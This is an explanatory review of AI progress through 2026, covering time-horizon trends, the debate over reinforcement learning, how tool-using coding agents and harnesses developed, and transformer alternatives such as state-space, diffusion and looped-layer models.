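The single S-curve failed within months, when Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes on the new tasks in February 2026. Those tasks also raise the time horizons of models from 2025, by 29% for o3 and 55% for GPT-5, but raising the curve's ceiling by 55% would only bring it to about 310 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a lower value for Opus 4.6 when it leaves out publicly available tasks, but at 431 minutes this is still well above 310. Other reasonable ways of fitting the model's success rates lower the original 719 minutes by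 up to 35%, to about 470.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that such fits are fragile because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. Ge and colleagues' single curve matched past results closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But the error is measured in minutes, so the longest time horizons dominate it, whereas METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

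This test doesn't rule out the two-part model, because the model matches METR's exponential up to July 2026. Later data from METR may not distinguish between them either, since METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

How soon progress in reasoning models slows depends partly on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new abilities. If it only makes the model use what it learned in pretraining more reliably, the gains should run out once the model solves nearly every problem it could have solved after pretraining alone. If it can teach new abilities, the limit is further off.

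Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the first view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to several hundred attempts per problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given many.

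A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. Training raises the chance to 80% for 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero for the rest. With one attempt, the original model solves 5% of the problems and the trained one 48%. With k attempts, the original model solves 1 − 0.95^k of the problems, which passes 60% at 18 attempts and approaches 100% at 256. The trained model is far more reliable but less varied, and it never solves more than 60%.

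Critics replied that one right answer among hundreds of attempts doesn't show that a model can solve the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if the working was correct too. By that measure, the trained models kept an advantage even with many attempts.

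Others objected that the training runs had been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it had. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original had been weakest.

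These results are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward, so it can't start with a problem the model never solves. But a model that becomes reliable at easier problems may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then reward those successes too. Short runs on familiar mathematics would therefore mostly sharpen existing abilities, while long runs on problems of graded difficulty could extend them. The studies on both sides used much smaller models and budgets than the leading developers use, so it is unclear which description fits the best models of 2026.

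The distinction often matters less to users. A correct answer among 256 candidates is of little use to someone who cannot check them. A model that answers correctly on the first attempt is a real improvement, even if an earlier model could have produced the same answer by chance.

### The slowdown that Epoch AI expected

In 2025, Epoch AI gave another reason to expect slower progress: limits on available compute. OpenAI had said it trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1, almost certainly referring to the reinforcement learning stage, and o3 came out only four months after o1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on this stage and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains.

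Compute for reinforcement learning could not keep growing tenfold every three to five months for long. The largest training runs used somewhat more than 10^26 operations, about 170 times as many as R1's reinforcement learning. At that rate, reinforcement learning would reach the same scale in seven to eleven months. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI concluded that progress in reasoning models might slow as well, perhaps within a year, though better data or algorithms could keep it fast.

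At least one company may have reached the compute limit early. xAI's slide at the Grok 4 launch in July 2025 implied that the company had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Epoch AI, however, treats this as the top of its range and puts o3's share at about 10%.

The ECI had shown no slowdown by June 2026. The best score rose by 12.4 points in the year to December 2025, from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by another 7.4 in the next six months, to Claude Fable 5. A straight line fits the whole period. In another 2025 article, the one that estimated the compute-equivalent gain, Epoch AI expected returns to reasoning training to stay high for at least a year. Judging by the ECI, they did.

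Epoch AI forecast that compute for reinforcement learning would soon grow more slowly and that progress might slow with it. Outsiders can check only the second prediction, because the leading developers don't publish how much compute they use for each stage of training. Growth in compute may have slowed as predicted while better methods, including training models to use tools, compensated. Or the companies may have had more room to scale than Epoch AI thought.

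## Language models that use tools and write code

A language model on its own works only with the text it is given. It can write a program but cannot run it, and it cannot open files. Between 2021 and 2026 developers removed these limits one at a time by connecting models to search engines, calculators and ordinary computers. The result is an agent, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) defines in *2025: The year in LLMs* as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A harness is the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools, instructions and memory. Each step was modest, but many programmers remember a sudden change in late 2025.

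### From single programs to tool calls, 2021 to 2023

OpenAI's Codex was a GPT model trained further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave it 164 small programming problems and checked every answer by running tests. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% and GPT-3 solved none. A variant trained further on correct functions solved 37.7%, and with 100 attempts per problem it wrote at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. The team had to run the tests to find that program. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, the variant solved 44.5%. The 77.5% is an upper bound, because the same tests selected the program and defined success, but the gap shows how much running the code could help. Codex never received the test results,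 so it could not use them to correct its mistakes.

In the same year, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) had GPT-3 browse the web over many steps to answer questions. The model received a question and a written summary of the current web page, and replied with a command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. A program carried out the command and wrote a new summary, and the cycle repeated. GPT-3 had never seen the command format, so the team trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. They also trained a second network on human preferences, as OpenAI later did for InstructGPT, and used it to choose the best of 64 answers. Raters preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time. The team also tried reinforcement learning, which helped less than choosing among many answers. Both this loop and reinforcement learning on tool use therefore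 existed by 2021, though only for one tool.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a loop of written thoughts, actions and their results could work without changing a model's weights. The prompt contained a few worked examples of the loop. With one or two examples, PaLM beat systems trained on a thousand or more tasks by 34 percentage points in a text-based household game and by 10 in a simulated web shop. The gains on factual questions were smaller. On one set, PaLM answered 27.4% correctly with thoughts and a search tool, 25.7% with the tool alone, and 29.4% with chain-of-thought prompting and no tool. In the loop, it also sometimes kept repeating the same thought and action.

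Researchers disagree about why ReAct prompting worked. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains to prompt examples that closely resembled the test tasks, and finds little benefit from alternating thoughts with actions. The method still let anyone with access to a good model build an agent by writing a prompt.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, built tool use into the weights through ordinary next-token prediction. A model with 6.7 billion weights inserted possible tool calls into existing text, and a program ran them. The team kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict:

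loss without the result − loss with the result ≥ threshold

One example is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." Seeing that 400 / 1400 is 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict, so a calculator call just before it would pass the filter. The model then trained on the text with the surviving calls inserted. Whenever it later wrote a call, a program paused it, ran the tool and inserted the result. On three tests of factual knowledge, the model beat the best comparable model without tools by 5 to 19 points. It also beat GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. But the team allowed only one call per input, so the model could not use the result of one call in another.

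Tool use became a standard product feature on 13 June 2023, with OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). A developer describes the available functions in a fixed format, and the model replies with the name of a function and its inputs. The developer's code then runs the function and returns the result. In a note on the release, Willison called this effectively an implementation of ReAct. ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, from the same year, ran the Python programs the model wrote and returned their output, so the model could read the error message from its own program and try again, which Codex could not do.

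### An agent fixes a small bug

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a customer reports being charged £4.99 for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The harness first assembles a text from general instructions, a description of each tool and the bug report. The model reads the text and writes some reasoning, then a tool call to search the code for "delivery". The harness recognises the call by its format, stops the model, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from the longer text.

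The search finds a file called delivery.py, and the next call opens it. One line sets the fee to zero if the total is greater than 50. For a total of exactly 50 the condition is false, which would explain the complaint. The model writes a short test that places a £50 order, and the harness runs it. The test fails because the fee is 4.99 instead of 0, so the model has reproduced the bug. Its next call changes "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and the following call runs all the project's tests.

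The new test passes, but an old one now fails, because the basket page has its own copy of the rule and shows a different fee from the checkout. The model searches for other places where the code compares a total with 50, corrects the second file and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The model writes a summary without a tool call, and the harness ends the loop.

The model ran nine times in this example, and only the growing text carried over from one run to the next. It overlooked the basket page at first but was able to correct the mistake because the failed test result was added to that text. A model that had to write the whole fix in one go would have stopped after changing delivery.py.

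### GPT-4 with retrieval and in SWE-agent

Researchers can measure how much such a loop helps by keeping the model fixed and changing the harness. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, along with each project's code from before the fix. A solution counts only if it passes the tests that go with the original fix and the older features still work. The projects average 438,000 lines, far more than a 2023 model could process at once, so in the simplest set-up a search program picked files that shared words with the report, and the model wrote its complete fix in one answer.

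With this kind of retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, solved 1.31% of the tasks, or about 30. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran the same model in a loop on the same tasks, and it solved 12.47%, or 286. Because the model was the same, the harness accounts for the whole difference. The average cost of a solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.59.

Retrieval failed in several ways. In almost half the tasks, the search program found none of the files that the real fix had changed, even when it could return 27,000 tokens of code. Only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's fixes were in a format that a program could apply. Even if all of them had been usable and had worked as often as that 27%, the score would have been only about 5%. An earlier version of GPT-4 solved just 3.4% of tasks when Jimenez and colleagues showed it the lines that needed changing. Most of SWE-agent's gain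 therefore probably came from running code and correcting mistakes.

Yang and colleagues also compared three harnesses on an easier subset of 300 tasks.

| Harness for GPT-4 Turbo | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, one answer | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Loop with an ordinary command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| Loop with SWE-agent's own commands | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The loop alone multiplied the score by about four, and the special commands multiplied it by a further 1.6. The paper's introduction gives a larger benefit for the commands, 10.7 percentage points, but that figure comes from comparing SWE-agent with a command-line agent that had no worked demonstration in its prompt. The difference is 7.0 points when both agents have a demonstration and 9.0 when neither does.

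SWE-agent's commands show the model 100 lines of a file at a time, replace a chosen range of lines, and reject edits that contain syntax errors. Removing the edit command cut the score from 18.0% to 10.3%. Some features that people like lowered the score. When the search command showed its results one by one, as many code editors do, the model often paged through every match until it ran out of budget. It solved 12.0% of tasks that way, compared with 15.7% with no search command. With only 300 tasks, chance can easily move a score by two points, so the smaller differences in these comparisons mean little.

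The harness also changed which model did better. With retrieval on the full set, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79%, almost three times as many as GPT-4 Turbo. In SWE-agent, which the team had designed around GPT-4 Turbo, Opus solved 10.46% and fell behind GPT-4 Turbo. Weaker models did poorly in SWE-agent, some because they could not take in enough text. How much a harness adds therefore depends on the model, and Yang and colleagues measured the gain for two models from early 2024.

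### Training inside the loop

Nobody had trained GPT-4 Turbo to work in SWE-agent. In 2025 the leading developers began to sell models and harnesses made for each other. On 24 February Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a harness that runs in a programmer's terminal. Willison considers Claude Code the most impactful release of the year, although Anthropic did not announce it separately. In April OpenAI released o3, which can call tools in the middle of its reasoning, for example to search the web, read the results and run a calculation. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 both how and when to use tools.

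Training works as it does for other reasoning models, except that each attempt is a whole run of tool calls. The model works on a task in an isolated copy of a codebase, and the reward depends on whether the tests pass at the end. Training applies to everything the model wrote during the attempt, including its searches and edits, but normally not to the tools' output, because the model did not write it.

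A run of 40 tool calls gets a single reward, so training on a successful run also reinforces any pointless searches in it. It takes many runs for training to separate these from useful habits, such as reproducing a bug before changing anything. The runs are also slow because each one includes waiting for real programs to finish.

SWE-bench showed that training tasks could come from past code changes. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 changes and kept those that came with a test that failed before the change and passed after it. Anyone can apply the same filter to other projects and use the results for training. In 2023 the team trained two models to imitate 19,000 past fixes, but neither solved more than 0.7% of the benchmark when relying on retrieval to find the relevant code. Finished fixes don't include the searching and testing that produced them, whereas reinforcement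 learning in a loop rewards whatever searching and testing leads to a working fix.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI whom Willison quotes, attributes most of the progress of 2025 to longer reinforcement learning on models of about the same size. Outsiders cannot check this, but it would explain why agents improved so much while the loop they run in hardly changed.

Developers also trained models to do some of the work that the harness used to do. ReAct needed examples in the prompt to show the model how to call a tool, but later models learned the format in training. When a task grew too long for the model to take in at once, Claude Code summarised the earlier part. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work across such summaries. A comparison of models in 2026 therefore covers some work that the harness would have done two years earlier.

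### November 2025

Willison (2026) collected reports from programmers who noticed a sudden improvement in coding agents at the end of 2025. Karpathy wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The writer and programmer Paul Ford said Claude Code suddenly got much better in November. Max Woolf, a former sceptic, called Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors an order of magnitude better than models released just months before.

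The reports disagree about which models were responsible. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. In January 2026 Willison named GPT-5.2 as the other model of that month, and *November Inflection* (2026), on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, also names it. But GPT-5.2 came out in December. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1, on the 12th, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on the 19th. Willison names the GPT-5.1 models in his later accounts.

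Measurements from the time show no comparable jump. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, compared with 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already available. In METR's table of January 2026, the 50% time horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. That is about 0.6 doublings in three and a half months, while METR's trend since 2024 predicted more than one. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, so a jump is possible, but METR's data can be explained without one.

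A small gain in reliability at each step can make a model much more useful. If one failure ruins the job, the chances of success at each step multiply, as they do in METR's longer tasks.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

If the success rate of each step rises from 98% to 99.5%, the success rate of a ten-step job rises from 82% to 95%, which a user might barely notice. On a 50-step job it more than doubles, from 36% to 78%. The longest job that succeeds at least half the time grows from 34 steps to 138. SWE-bench consists mostly of short jobs, since the original fixes change 33 lines on average, so it would understate the difference for someone who builds whole applications.

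The decision to use an agent at all makes the change sharper still. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes. If the result is wrong, the programmer does the job by hand after all. The expected time is

20 + 60 × (1 − chance of success) minutes

At a 36% chance of success this comes to 58 minutes, so the agent saves almost no time. At 78% it comes to 33 minutes. Programmers who tried an agent would have given up on it before this improvement but used it every day afterwards. Willison (2026) describes this experience in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. Before Opus 4.5 he had to correct Claude Code so often that it did not clearly speed him up, but afterwards its first result was usually right.

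The table assumes that one failure ruins the job, but real agents can recover from errors. In SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo made at least one invalid edit in 52% of its runs. Any attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance fell to 57.2%, and it kept falling with further failures. Better recovery has the same effect as fewer mistakes. If a model makes a mistake in 5% of its steps, raising its recovery rate from 60% to 90% cuts the share of steps that ruin the job from 2% to 0.5%, so step reliability rises from 98% to 99.5%. Karpathy credits the new models with more coherence over long tasks and more tenacity, which fits this explanation, but nobody has published step-by-step error rates for the models of November 2025 that would test it.

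Willison and *November Inflection* also mention the Christmas holidays, when programmers had time to try the new models on their own projects. Many people therefore discovered several months of improvement in the same few weeks, as users of Google Translate had in 2016. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison calls the new models incremental improvements that crossed an invisible line.

In a post on 24 November 2026, the anniversary of Opus 4.5, he listed three inflection points in twelve months. The first was in November 2025. The second was in June and July 2026, when he found that models such as Claude Fable 5 could solve most problems by brute force if they had a clear goal and the right tools. The third was in September and October, when models became good at 3D modelling and at making games that were fun to play. He could not decide whether Claude Fable 5.2 was a fourth. These are one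 enthusiastic user's impressions, and a different user would have chosen different points. If ability rises steadily and different jobs need different levels of it, a busy user will find every few months that models can do a new kind of job.

### The agents of 2026 and Astra's two scores

In 2024 Yang and colleagues gave SWE-agent a text-only interface because models could not operate programs with windows and buttons. By September 2026, *CUA-SWE* (2026) was testing agents on software tasks that combine writing code with using a graphical interface. Models could also write some of the tools they needed during a task. When Willison asked Fable 5 to fix a display fault in a web browser, it wrote a screenshot program and a small server to record what the browser was doing.

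Some companies give agents most of a programmer's job. Ball works at Amp, which makes and sells coding agents, and writes in *Joy & Curiosity #105* that agents there release software to customers, monitor it, read the logs and investigate database problems. They have almost all of Ball's access but cannot write to the database. Ball also describes programmers elsewhere whose employers ration or distrust agents. Ball lists three new ways of using the models that changed the work at Amp in 2026: moving development to remote machines, asking agents to prove that their work is correct, and giving them this access.

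A newer model is not always a better agent. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and he kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5.

*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that interfaces like SWE-agent's are transitional, needed only because existing software was designed for people. It proposes redesigning that software so that machines can call it directly. That would move work out of the harness again, this time into the programs that agents use.

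For now, a model's score can still depend heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two scores for OpenAI's flagship model on the same day in September. Astra scored 62.7% in a standard harness designed to work with any developer's models, and 99.9% in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts.

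These features matter because a long game produces more text than a model can use well, so the system has to select what to keep. SWE-agent had the same problem on a smaller scale. It solved 18.0% of tasks when it shortened old results to one line each and 15.0% when it kept everything. OpenAI probably trained Astra to work with OpenAI's own context features, though this is not confirmed. If so, the standard harness removes something the model relies on. The higher score then shows what OpenAI's system can do, while the lower one is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, which is how ARC Prize uses it.

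A chart that compared the best earlier result in the standard harness with Astra's 99.9% would exaggerate the latest step by 37 points, because Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. Better models still account for most of the progress since ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. The best model scored 0.5% then, so the rise to 62.7% in six months covers well over half of the distance to a perfect score.

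### Whether an agent is still a language model

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of purely neural AI, argues that running code makes these systems partly symbolic. A symbolic program follows explicit rules exactly, so the Python interpreter divides 400 by 1,400 the same way every time, whereas a neural network produces a likely answer. Marcus has argued for decades that AI would need to combine symbolic and neural methods, and he regards tool-using models as evidence that he was right. The opposing view, expressed in Willison's definition, is that an agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, and that the tools do not change what the model is. Which description fits better depends on which part of the system is being described.

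Language models that use tools are still the same kind of network. Toolformer needed no new layers or vocabulary, because its tool calls were ordinary text. The companies do not publish the full designs of their best models of 2026, but tool use does not require anything other than a transformer.

Pretraining teaches a model to estimate which text comes next. Reinforcement learning changes the objective, so the model's probabilities then reflect which actions earned a reward. In a strict sense, the result is no longer a model of language. This was already true of InstructGPT in 2022, though few people stopped calling its successors language models. By this standard, the break from language modeling came before agents and has little to do with tools.

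Agents still take in and produce sequences of tokens. Some of the output now has effects because a harness treats it as a command, and many agents also take in screenshots. An agent that works only with text is still clearly a language model, but at least the word "language" is too narrow for one that looks at a screen.

Marcus's case is strongest on where the computation happens, and "partly symbolic" accurately describes the whole system. When an agent writes a program to sort a million records, the network does none of the sorting. The harness also contains symbolic rules that people wrote by hand, such as SWE-agent's rejection of invalid edits. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 1.31% to 12.47% entirely because of changes outside the network.

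The symbolic part does not necessarily explain the progress. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without any tools, so a great deal of difficult reasoning can happen inside the network. The designs that Marcus has traditionally favoured also build symbols into the reasoning mechanism, whereas an agent's network receives the interpreter's output as more text. The interpreter is an old technology that has changed little since 2023. Better harnesses account for some of the improvement in agents since then, but the network has changed most, through its training.

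## Designs proposed to replace the transformer

Researchers proposed several designs to replace the transformer during this period, but none had done so by the end of 2026. State-space models and linear attention came closest. They now make up most of the layers in some leading models, but the remaining layers still use ordinary attention.

### GPT-2 and the open models of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their best models, so a comparison has to rely on open-weight models, whose developers release the trained weights and usually describe the network. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists the components of more than a hundred of them in *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The table compares the largest GPT-2 with two models from 2026, Reflection Beam and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

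| | GPT-2 XL (2019) | Reflection Beam (October 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 501 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights used per token | all | 23 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 52 | 93 |
| Longest text | about 1,000 tokens | about 1 million | about 1 million |
| Attention | full in every layer | full in 9 layers, last 512 tokens in 43 | full in 24 layers, linear in 69 |
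| Position markers | absolute | rotary in the 43 local layers, none in the other 9 | none |
| Experts used per token | has none | 8 of 256 | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared |

All three models are stacks of layers, and nearly every layer has two parts. One part combines information from different tokens, and the other, the feed-forward block, processes each token separately. Most of the changes since 2019 save memory or computation.

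To write the next token, a transformer needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, so it stores them. GPT-2 XL stores 300 kilobytes per token, according to its entry in the *LLM Architecture Gallery*. At that rate, a text of a million tokens would take about 300 gigabytes. Developers have found several ways to store or read less:

- Grouped-query attention lets several attention heads share one set of keys and values.
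- Latent attention stores a compressed version of them.
- Sliding-window layers look only at the most recent tokens.
- Sparse attention keeps everything, but a small extra network picks the earlier tokens worth reading, often 2,048 of them.

Kimi K3 needs only 27 kilobytes per token, partly because 69 of its layers store no keys and values at all.

GPT-2 had a separate marker for each position in the text. Rotary markers rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the match between two tokens reflects the distance between them. Kimi K3 has no position markers, but its linear-attention layers read the tokens in order. Normalisation, which keeps each layer's numbers in a standard range, has become simpler. GPT-2 subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their spread, while Reflection Beam uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Modal,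 a cloud computing company, says this saves computation with little loss in performance.

The largest change is the mixture of experts. As Raschka explains, it replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many blocks of the same size or smaller, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 needs enough memory for all 2.8 trillion of its weights but uses under 4% of them on each token, so it needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion weights. This change was gradual too. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), Google's GShard used two experts per token in 2020, and Kimi K2 used 8 out of 384 in 2025.

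Raschka has asked whether the field has made groundbreaking changes since GPT-2 or only polished the same foundations. Polishing fairly describes Reflection Beam, since each of its components is a modest modification of an earlier one. Kimi K3 is harder to classify because three-quarters of its layers do not use ordinary attention.

The closed models could differ more from GPT-2 than either of these, but one piece of indirect evidence suggests that they don't need to, because a model with a published design, Kimi K3, comes close to their scores. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The best closed models of mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.9 and 58.9.

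### State-space and linear-attention models

State-space and linear-attention layers replace the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size, as LSTMs did. In Mamba-2, a well-known state-space design, the memory is a table of numbers that changes with each token:

new memory = decay × old memory + write direction × input

The layer produces an output by multiplying the table by a read direction. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that an earlier token's contribution equals the match between its write direction and the current read direction, multiplied by all the decays in between. If the decay is always 0.99, for example, 37% of a contribution is left after 100 more tokens. The layer computes the decay and both directions from the tokens, so it can keep some information for longer.

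Mamba-2's factors, unlike an LSTM's, do not depend on the layer's previous output, so a graphics processor can handle long stretches of text at once during training.

Kimi K3's linear layers use a more careful rule, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out in full. In simplified form:

new memory = decayed memory + strength × (value − recalled value) × key

The layer first looks up the value the memory already returns for the token's key, then writes only the difference between that and the right value. Different parts of the memory can also decay at different rates.

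A fixed-size memory reduces the computation needed for long texts, because the work per token does not grow with the length of the text. But it can't store every earlier token separately. IBM's *Hybrid thinking* says that early Mamba models handled very long texts well but did worse than transformers at tasks such as learning from a few examples in the prompt. IBM's Granite 4.0 models therefore add an occasional attention layer to a network made mostly of Mamba-2 layers. IBM claims memory savings of up to 70%.

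Hybrids have the best published results against transformers. *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot AI's report on a 48-billion-weight model, claims that its hybrid was the first to beat full attention in fair comparisons, on both short and long texts. Moonshot then used the same basic design for Kimi K3, which has 58 times as many weights. The company's report, *Kimi K3*, claims about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2. The company's figure also covers changes to the experts and to the connections between layers, so it doesn't measure the effect of linear attention alone.

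Models without attention have done less well. In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a pure Mamba model to imitate a transformer with a billion weights. Its perplexity of 14.01 was close to the transformer's 13.86, but it remained clearly behind on some tasks. Average prediction error is known to miss such differences. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models with similar overall quality can differ a lot in how well they recall a specific item from the text.

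Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the mechanisms in 138 model descriptions. Thirty-one of the models combine attention with linear-attention, Mamba or similar recurrent layers, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention. Because the count includes several versions of some models, it is a better measure of what developers publish than of how many independently chose each design. In Tan and colleagues' list of eleven leading open-weight models from September 2026, five have recurrent layers, and all eleven can still look up individual earlier tokens.

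Not every developer has moved in this direction. MiniMax, another Chinese company, released a hybrid with linear attention, went back to full attention in its next design, and then adopted sparse attention. State-space and linear-attention models have succeeded as components, but so far they have not completely replaced the transformer among the leading developers.

### Diffusion language models

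An ordinary language model writes from left to right and runs the whole network for each token, while a masked diffusion model starts with blanks and can fill in several per run. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens, and the network learns to predict them from the rest. To write, the network predicts all the blanks, keeps the highest-confidence predictions, and runs again to fill the remaining blanks. The network is usually a transformer, so diffusion changes the order of writing but leaves the architecture largely unchanged.

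The main objection to diffusion language models has been the amount of compute needed to train them. An often-cited 2025 study by Nie and colleagues found that they needed about 16 times the compute of ordinary models to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with newer methods in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 models, with up to 10^20 operations each in the main comparison.

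| Diffusion model | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Whole text at once, old scoring | 17.8 |
| The same models, new scoring | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens, improved network | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8 tokens, improved network | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4 tokens, improved network | 3.0 |

The old scoring averaged over random orders of filling in the blanks, although the models never use a random order when they write. The new scoring uses their actual order. This correction removed more than a quarter of the gap without any change to the models.

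The other savings came from changes in design. A block diffusion model writes blocks from left to right and fills in the tokens within each block in parallel. Smaller blocks need less training compute but allow less parallel writing, and a model with one-token blocks would be an ordinary language model. Part of the gap therefore closed because the design became more like the ordinary language models it was meant to replace.

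More compute probably won't close the rest of the gap. The exponents in Wang and colleagues' fits are 0.0618 for the ordinary model and 0.0624 for the improved diffusion model with blocks of 32. Because the exponents are so similar, the gap stays nearly constant as budgets grow, unlike the gap between LSTMs and transformers. It persisted in a further test with three times the largest budget.

A developer might accept higher training costs for faster answers. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* gives figures from the start-up Inception for its February 2026 model. Mercury 2 writes about 1,000 tokens per second and answers in 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It scored 91 to Gemini's 78 on AIME, but 74 to 90 on doctoral-level science questions and 67 to 91 on a coding test. Google showed its own diffusion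 model in May 2025 but had said nothing more about it when Mercury 2 launched. Diffusion models compete with small, fast models but have not yet come near the best ones.

### Reasoning in hidden states

A reasoning model picks each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 160,000, so each token carries about 17 bits of information. Inside Kimi K3, each layer passes 7,168 numbers per token to the next. Supporters of hidden-state reasoning, also called latent reasoning, want the model to do more of its reasoning in these numbers before it produces a token.

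The mildest version runs some layers more than once. Raschka describes three such models from October and November 2026.

| Model | Distinct layers | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's looped 4-billion-weight model | 36 | 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 | 106 |

GLM-5.4, for instance, runs its middle 28 layers twice, which adds about a third to the number of layers run but needs no extra weights. The gallery does not measure how much the repeated layers improve the answers. The number of repeats is fixed in all three designs, so a hard question gets no more hidden computation per token than an easy one.

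A more radical version would feed the output of the network's last layer back in as the next input, without choosing a token, for as many steps as the problem needs. People would not be able to read these hidden steps as they can written reasoning. The steps would also have to be computed one after another during training, whereas a transformer can train on all the tokens of written reasoning at once.

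In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the start-up Pathway, presents latent reasoning as part of the company's effort to move beyond transformers. She is describing her own company's product. Looped layers have begun to appear in otherwise ordinary transformers, but reasoning that mostly skips text is still at the research stage.

### Networks that keep learning

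The weights of a deployed language model normally stay fixed. The model can use what is in the current text, and the software around it can save notes for it, but a continual-learning design would change the weights themselves through use.

Training on new examples shifts weights that older knowledge depends on, so a network can lose old skills as it gains new ones. A company would also have to store a separate set of changes for each customer, and it could no longer test one fixed model before release.

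Some designs change only a small part of the network as the model reads. Titans, which Tan and colleagues discuss, combines sliding-window attention with a memory that is itself a small neural network, and only the memory's weights change. Kimi K3's linear layers do something similar on a smaller scale. They correct their memory by the difference between the right value and the recalled one, which is the same calculation as one training step on a single-layer network. What they learn this way lasts only as long as the current text.

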